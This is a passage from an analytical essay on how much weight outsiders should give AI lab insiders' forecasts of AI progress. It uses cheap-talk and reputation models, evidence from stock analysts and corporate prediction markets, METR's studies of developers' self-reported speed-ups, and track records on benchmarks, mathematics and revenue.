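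Cotra, who works at METR, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based her argument on METR's assessment of the company, though she did not take part in it or see the redacted evidence. Her reading suggests that Anthropic's wording was too cautious, as one might expect from a company facing lawsuits and extra duties. However, it is hard to tell how much of a speed-up comes from AI, and a company near the threshold could honestly be unsure which side it was on.

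The sentence is more credible than a similar remark in an interview. Investors who believe in the business plan would welcome it, but it also gives regulators and the public a reason to ask whether Anthropic is meeting its commitments. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a speaker can sometimes be more truthful in public than in private, because one audience's reaction discourages the lie that would please the other.

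The sentence is also vague. It appeared among the risk factors, where companies routinely list things that probably won't happen, and "may imminently" could describe a probability of 30% or 90%. Outsiders can reasonably conclude from it that Anthropic's internal estimates were near the threshold, but they can't get a precise number to include in an aggregate forecast.

### Why a biased speaker can say only so much

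Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without penalty and that the listener can't check. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that when the listener knows the speaker is biased, cheap talk can convey only coarse information.

Suppose the insider's real estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the insider wants the listener to believe a number 10 points higher. If the listener took reports at face value, an insider who believed 40% would say 50%. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the insider would start adding 20, and soon the listener could learn nothing from exact numbers.

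The insider can still convey something with two broad messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". The listener's best estimate is the middle of the stated range, which is 15% after the low message and 65% after the high one. An insider who believes exactly 30% wants the listener to believe 40%, which is 25 points from both estimates, so either message suits this insider equally well. Insiders who believe a lower number do better with the low message, and those who believe a higher number do better with the high one, so no insider gains by lying.

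An insider with bias b, written as a fraction, can use N different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so a more biased insider has fewer messages available.

| Insider's bias | Most messages possible | Listener's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 6 points |
| 5 points | 3 | 13 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 29 points, the same as hearing nothing |

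The listener in this model knows the bias and allows for it, so they aren't fooled on average, but the bias reduces how much they learn. With a 10-point bias upwards, the low message narrows the probability to a range of 30 points and the high message only to a range of 70. So when an insider known to favour high numbers says that a capability is far off, the listener learns more precisely what the insider believes than when the same insider says it is close.

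### Forecasting for reputation

Insiders may care more about looking well informed than about what outsiders believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* that this motive can lead forecasters to understate or exaggerate their private evidence, depending on how others reward them.

Suppose the accepted view is that a capability will arrive in 24 months, while an insider's private evidence, taken alone, suggests 12. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is the midpoint, 18 months.

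If employers will later compare the forecast with the actual date to judge how good the insider's evidence was, the insider has a reason to shade the forecast towards the accepted view. For example, if the accepted view is 24 months and the insider's private evidence points to 12, an insider who gives the two equal weight expects the capability in about 18 months. Employers who assume forecasts are honest will infer from a forecast of 18 months that the evidence pointed to 12. But the insider would look best informed if the evidence seemed to point to 18, and a forecast of 21 months, halfway between 24 and 18, would make employers think it did. Once employers realise this, they stop taking forecasts at face value, and in equilibrium the forecasts become imprecise, much as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

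A contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins has the opposite effect. Many rivals will forecast about 24 months, so even a correct forecast near that figure is unlikely to win. A more unusual forecast is less likely to be right but has fewer competitors. If there are very many rivals, each with separate evidence of the same quality, the insider's best forecast in this example is about 16.6 months.

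AI lab staff can be rewarded for agreeing with colleagues or for standing out. An employee who depends on a manager's good opinion may stay close to the usual view inside the lab, which could itself be much more optimistic than the view outside. Someone seeking an audience online has more reason to make bold predictions, since people remember the one person who called a breakthrough early and forget most of those who were wrong. Outsiders have reputations to protect too, and a professional forecaster may be reluctant to move far from the rest of a panel because of a rumour.

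### Evidence from stock analysts

Stock analysts provide some of the best evidence on advisers who have both better information and a reason to mislead. When a company goes public, investment banks called underwriters sell its shares, and analysts at those banks often recommend the shares to investors. These analysts might know more than others because the underwriters have examined the company closely, but the banks also want to please the company, which is their client.

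*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared the two explanations using US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than other analysts in the first month after the rules allowed them to comment. The table shows how the recommended shares performed relative to the market or to similar companies.

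| Who recommended the shares | Around the recommendation | Over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter's analyst | +2.7% | about −5% |
| Other analyst | +4.4% | about +13% |

If the underwriters' analysts had used better information honestly, their recommendations should have done better, not worse. Their picks were better when they recommended companies that other banks had taken public, which suggests that the problem was the conflict of interest rather than a lack of skill.

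Investors allowed for underwriters' conflict of interest by reacting about 40% less to their recommendations. The shares then underperformed, so this discount was too small. People who know that an adviser has a conflict of interest may still trust them too much.

The comparison with lab staff is imperfect. Most employees own shares in their lab, which gives them a more personal interest in its success than an analyst has in a client's. But one engineer's forecast is unlikely to move the share price, and many lab employees took the job because they already believed in fast progress.

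### Calculating the discount

Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows the speaker's bias. An outsider usually knows only that an insider might have said the same thing whatever the evidence. How much to discount the insider's claim then depends on how likely that is.

In the earlier example, the prior is 10% and the private evidence is 21 times as likely if the capability is coming as if it isn't. That ratio would hold if insiders saw such evidence in 84% of cases where the capability is coming and 4% of cases where it isn't. In 1,000 cases, the capability would be coming in 100. Honest insiders would report the evidence in 84 of those and in 36 of the other 900, so 84 of their 120 reports, or 70%, would be right.

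Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the insider would make the same report regardless. This adds 45 reports among the 900 cases in which nothing is coming, before counting any honest ones. In total there are about 85 correct reports and 79 false ones, and the listener should hold 52%. If the evidence is E and the chance of an automatic report is e, the report multiplies the odds by

[e + (1 − e) × P(E if coming)] / [e + (1 − e) × P(E if not coming)].

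| Chance that the insider would say it regardless | What the listener should hold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% |

The results depend slightly on how often insiders see the evidence. With rates of 70% and 3.3%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the listener's probability should be 49% if the chance is 5% and 21% if it is 30%.

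Even a small chance of an automatic report matters because honest false alarms are rare. They occur in only 4% of cases where nothing is coming, so a 5% chance of an automatic report more than doubles the rate of false alarms. That chance also limits how much any report should raise the listener's estimate that something is coming. If it is 30%, the estimate in this example should never exceed 27%, even if the insider claims to have seen conclusive proof. Ten colleagues who make the same claim don't raise that limit if a shared incentive would have led all of them to make it anyway.

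An insider's past statements give some idea of how likely it is that incentives have distorted a new one. Distortion is more likely if the insider is an executive who has predicted a breakthrough every year than if they are an employee who has usually been cautious.

Statements against the speaker's interest need much less of a discount. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shareholder would announce a breakthrough whatever the evidence, but the shareholder reports having seen no striking evidence. The report must be honest, because someone who always announces breakthroughs would never make it. Seeing no striking evidence is six times as likely if the capability isn't coming (96% against 16%), so a listener who gave the capability a 10% chance should lower that to about 2%, just as if the shareholder had no conflict of interest.

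An alarming report can also go against the speaker's interest, for example when it would trigger costly safety rules or end their career. If this reduces the chance of an automatic report to 1%, the listener should assign a probability of 65%, close to the full 70%. In practice people have mixed motives, so outsiders should consider what a speaker would gain from a particular statement as well as where they work.

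### The case against listening to insiders

In December 2024 Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that industry insiders' predictions deserve little extra weight. They accepted that insiders see unreleased models, but thought this put insiders at most a few months ahead, which matters little for a three-year forecast. They thought universities had as much technical expertise as companies, and doubted that deep expertise helps much with extrapolating trends. They also pointed to the industry's financial interests and its poor record on earlier predictions, such as those about self-driving cars.

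The argument about the time advantage fits the random-walk model, in which a 2.5-month lead reduces the typical error of a three-year forecast by only about 4%. It is less convincing if insiders have learned that the rate of progress has changed.

The writers' views have developed since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and insiders have less of an advantage in forecasting such change.

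Narayanan and colleagues also objected in 2024 that whistleblowers had mostly turned out to rely on the same speculation as everyone else. When insiders' motives are doubted, their defenders usually point to people who resign or warn the public against their own interests, since these people aren't promoting their lab. But they may be sincere and still know little that outsiders don't.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

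Coxon's resignation is a good test of that reply. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that his stock options would have vested two months later. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

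Money can't easily explain Coxon's decision. He would have kept his options if he had only wanted to raise the share price, and he could have waited two months and kept them if he had only wanted attention. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't promoting a rival company. He did have something to gain, because his post spread widely and he wanted to influence policy, but giving up the options makes it likely that he believed what he wrote.

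Coxon's resignation supports the claim that some well-placed staff expect self-improving AI and fear it, but it adds little to a forecast of next year's capabilities. His public argument, as Stanciuc describes it, was mainly that safety work is inadequate to the pressure of competition. He gave no probability that any particular capability would arrive by a given date.

People who leave are also a selected group. If each of a company's 3,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming alarmed enough to resign publicly in an ordinary year, the chance of at least one such resignation that year is 95%. The fact that someone resigned is therefore almost no evidence that the company has discovered something alarming. The number of resignations is more informative. If an alarming discovery would triple the rate, nine resignations in a year would be about 49 times more likely after a discovery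 than without one. The true figure would be lower because one resignation can encourage others.

Those who stay are selected too, because the people most worried about the work have more reason to leave. This makes agreement from a current employee valuable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission deserves nearly full weight because it concerns work he leads and could embarrass his employer during a share sale. His 10% estimate is harder to use because it depends on when superintelligence arrives and whether people can control it, and his access to Anthropic's models gives him only part of the evidence needed to judge either.

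## Honest errors of people inside a lab

Honest insiders can still be wrong. Lab staff see more than outsiders do, but some of what they see is irrelevant to the forecast, and their colleagues may share their mistaken expectations.

### Why knowing more can make a forecast worse

Satopää and colleagues use a variant of their coin game to show how extra evidence can hurt forecasts. In the game, forecasters give the probability that a fair coin will land heads twice. Suppose a forecaster hears the results of two tosses but doesn't know that only one of them belongs to the game. The forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts average 25%, the true rate, so they aren't biased, and they contain as much information as those of someone who saw only the first toss. But they are completely wrong in a quarter of the rounds.

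| What the forecaster relies on | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so always 25% | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0.125 |
| The first toss, and a false belief that the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0.13 |
| The first toss, and an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0.25 |

A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated coin toss for evidence does worse than someone who knows nothing. Similarly, an insider who sees a new model pass a hard test has real evidence, but might also treat the team's excitement that week as evidence when it may not be.

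To measure these errors in real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues add bias and noise to the partial information framework, in which an event happens if the sum of all the evidence, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster has an impression of that sum, Z. Bias is how far Z is from Z* on average. Information, γ, is the covariance between Z and Z*, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise is the remaining variance in Z. The forecaster reports the probability

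p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The formula does not correct for bias or noise because the model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own. The model therefore describes honest errors. Better-informed forecasters also divide by a smaller number, which makes them more confident and magnifies their noise along with their evidence.

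Satopää and colleagues applied the model to superforecasters and untrained volunteers on 140 questions from the Good Judgment Project, using forecasts made 30 days before the questions closed. The superforecasters' lower noise accounted for a 23.5% reduction from the volunteers' Brier score, their lower bias for 15.0%, and their additional information for 8.1%. The superforecasters had almost twice as much information (0.60 against 0.32), but this explains only about a sixth of their advantage.

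The same estimates can show how someone would do with one group's information and the other group's bias and noise. These are the expected Brier scores from the model's formula:

| | Volunteers' bias and noise | Superforecasters' bias and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' information | 0.245 | 0.155 |
| Superforecasters' information | 0.229 | 0.130 |

In the model, a forecaster with better information but worse judgement scores 0.229, compared with 0.155 for one with worse information but better judgement. Always answering 20%, roughly the base rate for these questions, would score 0.160. The model's scores are higher than the groups' actual scores of 0.19 and 0.08, so their order matters more than their exact values.

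Lab researchers aren't untrained volunteers, and on some short-term questions they already know the answer. The comparison applies better to questions about the coming year, where they have some extra evidence but still have to judge what it means.

### Selection and the inside view

As with any crowd, asking more employees reduces noise but not a bias they share. Suppose a lab's employees give dates that are 6 months too early on average, and their individual answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 12 months. The typical error is then 13.4 months for one employee, 7.1 months for the average of ten, and still 6.1 months for the average of a hundred.

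Selection can give lab employees a shared bias even if none of them reasons badly. People who expect fast progress have more reason to join an AI lab than people who think the technology will stall. Suppose equally able researchers expect some capability in 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the 10% with the shortest estimates join labs. The new employees would expect it in just under 5 years on average, before seeing any private evidence.

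There is little direct evidence on how strong this effect is at AI labs. The people who join may also be right, since superforecasters have underestimated AI progress in recent years. But selection makes it useful to ask insiders what they thought before they joined. If the insider at 70% would have said 30% back then, private evidence has multiplied their odds by about 5.4, rather than the 21 it would take to get there from an outsider's 10%. Outsiders who trust their 10% starting point should then move to about 38%.

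Insiders may also be too optimistic about their own plans. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, distinguishes the "inside view", a forecast based on a project's details, from the "outside view", a forecast based on how similar projects went. The paper describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken, a member who was an expert on curricula recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had not used this evidence in making an estimate. The team finished after eight years.

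Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured the same error in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when the students estimated how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, their average answer was 49 days. In other experiments, people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. Outsiders may therefore be less prone to this error when they forecast a lab's work.

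A lab employee who knows the training schedule and the research plan can build a detailed inside view. The employee should be most careful when predicting things such as when the lab will finish a project. It is less clear that the planning fallacy applies to predictions of when AI will gain a capability, because capabilities sometimes appear without anyone planning them. The outside view is also harder to take when people disagree about which past cases are similar. For example, software projects often finish late, but AI systems have often reached benchmark scores earlier than forecasters expected.

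### Google's internal prediction markets

Google's internal prediction markets provide unusually detailed evidence on how employees forecast their own company. Between 2005 and 2007, staff used play money in 270 markets to bet on questions such as whether a product would launch on time. The price of a bet served as a probability, and successful traders had a better chance of winning a prize.

The traders were too optimistic. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) looked at markets with two possible outcomes, one better for Google than the other. With each trade counted equally, the better outcome had an average price of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that the optimism was concentrated in markets on whether projects would be completed, where the good outcome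 was overpriced by about 24 percentage points. In markets on demand for Google's products it was overpriced by only 4 points, which could be chance, and in markets on outside events it was underpriced by 11 points. One would expect this pattern if the inside view caused much of the optimism.

Some employees may instead have bet on their own projects to impress managers, which would be deliberate distortion. But optimism also rose by 3 or 4 points after a day when Google's share price rose by 2%, and the effect soon disappeared. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think such swings are more consistent with mood than with strategy. New employees were more optimistic than others, perhaps because optimists had chosen to work there or because most of them had come straight from university and didn't yet know how often deadlines slip.

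Employees also picked up opinions from the people around them. Cowgill and colleagues found that traders were 12–20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague sitting ten feet away had done so. People on different floors agreed no more than people in different cities. Google moved its staff to new desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check whether like-minded people had chosen to sit together. Traders' bets matched those of their current and recent neighbours, but not their future ones. Neighbours may have been sharing good evidence, but when several employees of one AI lab give the same forecast, they could still be repeating what they heard in one conversation.

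The market prices nevertheless forecast fairly well. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the published version of the study, reports that markets improved on experts' forecasts at all three companies studied, which included Google and Ford. In the 2013 version, the markets' mean squared error was 27% lower than the experts' at Google and about 25% lower at Ford, although the Ford difference could be due to chance. The Google comparison used only questions about demand, on which staff were barely optimistic, so it doesn't show that prices were accurate for project deadlines.

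Prices did well partly because employees corrected each other. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that members of a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades on it. They tended to be optimistic and didn't profit from being close to the project. Engineers who had worked longer at headquarters were less optimistic and made money by betting against them. The bias faded over the two and a half years as traders gained experience and the less successful ones quit.

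A panel that hears from only one lab employee gets none of this correction, and that employee could well be like the optimistic project member. A market open to the whole lab would probably give a better forecast. But Google's questions were settled within three months, so traders could learn from their mistakes, which nobody can do quickly with five-year questions about AI. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* reports that corporate markets in general have a mixed record. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four cases in which senior managers closed or limited a market after it predicted problems with a project.

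### How well developers judge their own speed

Insiders often support a forecast of fast progress by reporting how much AI already speeds up their work. METR tested such reports in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

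The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR's (2026) update on the research. After doing the tasks, the developers had changed their estimate by only 4 percentage points, although it had been wrong by 43.

The trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool they use every day is helping them at all. It doesn't show that AI slows developers down now, because it tested early-2025 tools with a small group who knew their projects very well, and AI has improved a lot since then.

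METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers. AI reduced task time by 18% for ten developers who had been in the first trial. For the 47 new ones, the reduction was 4%, which could be chance. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on METR's update on the trial, objects to posts that presented the 18% as a finding, because METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. Many developers had become so reliant on AI that they wouldn't work without it, even for part of a trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time reliably for people who used several AI agents at once. If the people who benefit most from AI refused to take part, the true gain was probably larger than measured. METR thinks developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence"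 of how much more.

The developers' estimates were biased, but they seem to have contained some information about where AI would help. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, though the data is weak. Lab staff may likewise be better at comparing two models, or two kinds of work, than at saying how much AI speeds them up. A forecaster could give more weight to an employee's claim that a new model helps much more than the last one, and less to the same employee's claim that it has doubled their output.

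### Surveys of technical staff

Trials are expensive and become harder to run as people grow unwilling to work without AI, so labs and researchers often rely on surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

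How much faster people work and how much more valuable their work becomes can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Counting the rest of the week at normal speed, this person works 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as fast. But if they wouldn't have built the website without AI, their week may be only slightly more valuable. So even when an insider truthfully reports working four times as fast, an outsider would be wrong to conclude that research is moving four times as fast.

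The answers about value may also be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of its questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also estimated, a year later, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial in which developers were slower with AI. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but they may still have overestimated AI's effect even in hindsight.

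Developers in the trial thought that tasks took 80% of the usual time when they took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people still made the same error, a reported doubling of speed would really be an increase of about a third, and a reported tripling would be a doubling. Nobody knows whether the factor has stayed the same, and today's users have much more experience.

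METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suggests four possible reasons. Its staff know about the trial, so they may have corrected their estimates, or overcorrected them. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or be less able to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR weakly favours the first explanation, that the correction was sensible. If so, reminding lab employees of past errors before asking for their estimates would be an easy way to improve those estimates. The sample was far from random, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while METR's staff and their contacts were much more likely to reply.

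Staff surveys can also make AI seem less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an employee survey to support its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence either way. Among other problems, the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model.

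Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. Even if 19 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't do their job, up to about 15% of the staff might think that it could, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't correct a misconception that the whole staff shared. METR therefore recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value that employees produce, and defining the questions more carefully. Asking other people might help with the errors employees make in judging their own work, though managers may share the lab's general optimism.

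### Company managers and outside analysts

Company earnings offer a longer record of insiders and outsiders forecasting the same thing. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of their companies' annual earnings per share with outside analysts' forecasts. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders would find hard to anticipate, such as when the company had unusually large inventories or was losing money. Analysts were more accurate when the company's fortunes followed economic conditions such as GDP and energy costs. When earnings moved mostly with the rest of the industry, the two were about equally accurate.

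This supports the earlier point that lab staff have a clearer advantage in forecasting their own company's revenue than in forecasting AI's effects on the wider economy. Forecasting when any company will reach a capability is most like forecasting at the industry level, where managers had no advantage. But this comparison probably underrates lab insiders. Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI, so an employee of one of them sees a larger share of the industry's progress than most managers see of theirs. Managers can also influence the earnings they have forecast by adjusting their company's accounts, but a lab can't change a model's capabilities that way.

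Managers tend to be overconfident even about their own companies. Bloomberg reported that in a 2021 survey of 357 finance chiefs and other executives at public companies, more than three-quarters thought it very likely that earnings would fall within the range they had given investors. Earnings fall within companies' ranges only about 30% of the time. If lab executives make the same mistake, an outsider could reasonably accept the middle of their range for the next model's release date but should widen the range considerably.

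## How insiders and outsiders have done on AI capabilities

Scored forecasts of AI are better evidence than the analogy with earnings forecasts, though most cover only the past few years. Todd's October 2026 comparison, which includes the most groups, found that superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred and lab leaders expected slightly faster. The general public's forecasts were also among the slowest, while AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress. Someone who expected developments in six to 18 months when lab leaders predicted them within six would have done pretty well.

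This ranking averages over many questions. Some outsiders forecast benchmark scores accurately, almost everyone was wrong about mathematics, and superforecasters have a better record on the wider effects of technology.

### Benchmark scores

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict, among other things, how well AI would do on several tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened.

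| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected the least. The pattern was similar in an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. Anyone can join Metaculus, so outsiders don't necessarily underestimate progress.

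More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and the public. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

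The experts were five years too slow on that question, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems. On a set that size, 14% is about two problems, 33% is five and 53% is eight, so a few lucky solutions could account for much of the difference.

FrontierMath is a larger test, with several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of its public panel expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most members, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

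Todd blames two mistakes, neither of which has much to do with access. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also thought about scores in percentage points, but steady progress looks more like a steady rise in log-odds. Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because the first adds about 0.7 to the log-odds and the second about 0.8. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next will make a forecast that is much too low.

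Another group of outsiders did far better on the same benchmark. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
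| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and an average of 81% of those ranges contained it across the five benchmarks.

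Their largest error was on Cybench. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the survey gave the best existing score as 35%, because its organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding those ten points to the median forecast would have halved the 20-point error. Many respondents also thought labs would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

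Most of these people followed AI Digest on social media or read its newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some may have worked at labs, but the group as a whole had no special access. It nevertheless predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, while most LEAP panellists, who made their forecasts more than half a year later, expected less than 32% for the end of 2026.

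### Mathematics

Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI's models solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

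LEAP asked a similar question in August and September 2025. In *Wave 2* (2025), experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Many of the more doubtful panellists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate implies a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and a 19% chance by the end of 2030. The experts' estimates for 2027 and 2030 are therefore almost exactly what one would get by assuming that AI did not change the pace of mathematics.

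Some panellists had a technical reason for low estimates. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, so a panellist could expect AI to solve a problem in 2026 and still doubt that the question would resolve by 2027. A two-year delay would explain little of the 28-year error in the researcher survey.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that the lab and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. LEAP found that panellists with high forecasts often treated his statement as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing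 anything serious to these problems.

Hassabis named the right kind of problem and missed the date by about two months, so the panellists who trusted his statement made better forecasts. But he was talking about DeepMind's own project, and the solution came from OpenAI. A forecaster who believed DeepMind was about to succeed would have been right about the date partly by luck. The statement was still evidence that people close to the problem thought it could soon be solved.

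Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Schmidt thought it likely that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

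Outsiders still underestimated AI capabilities in 2026, when they had much more evidence. In May, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that a model would score 90% or more by the end of the year on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

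The traders were partly forecasting how well the test worked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. A model can't score 90% if much of the answer key is wrong, so a trader who suspected errors had good reason to doubt that one would. The update also makes it slightly unfair to compare forecasts from 2025 with scores from late 2026, but it can't explain the whole gap between 32% and 94%.

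### Revenue

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmarks well but badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that figure.

Old information explains part of this error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year by that December. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap. Finance staff at the labs would have known the newer figure, so that 40% is roughly how much private information would have helped. The rest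 of the error came from revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected.

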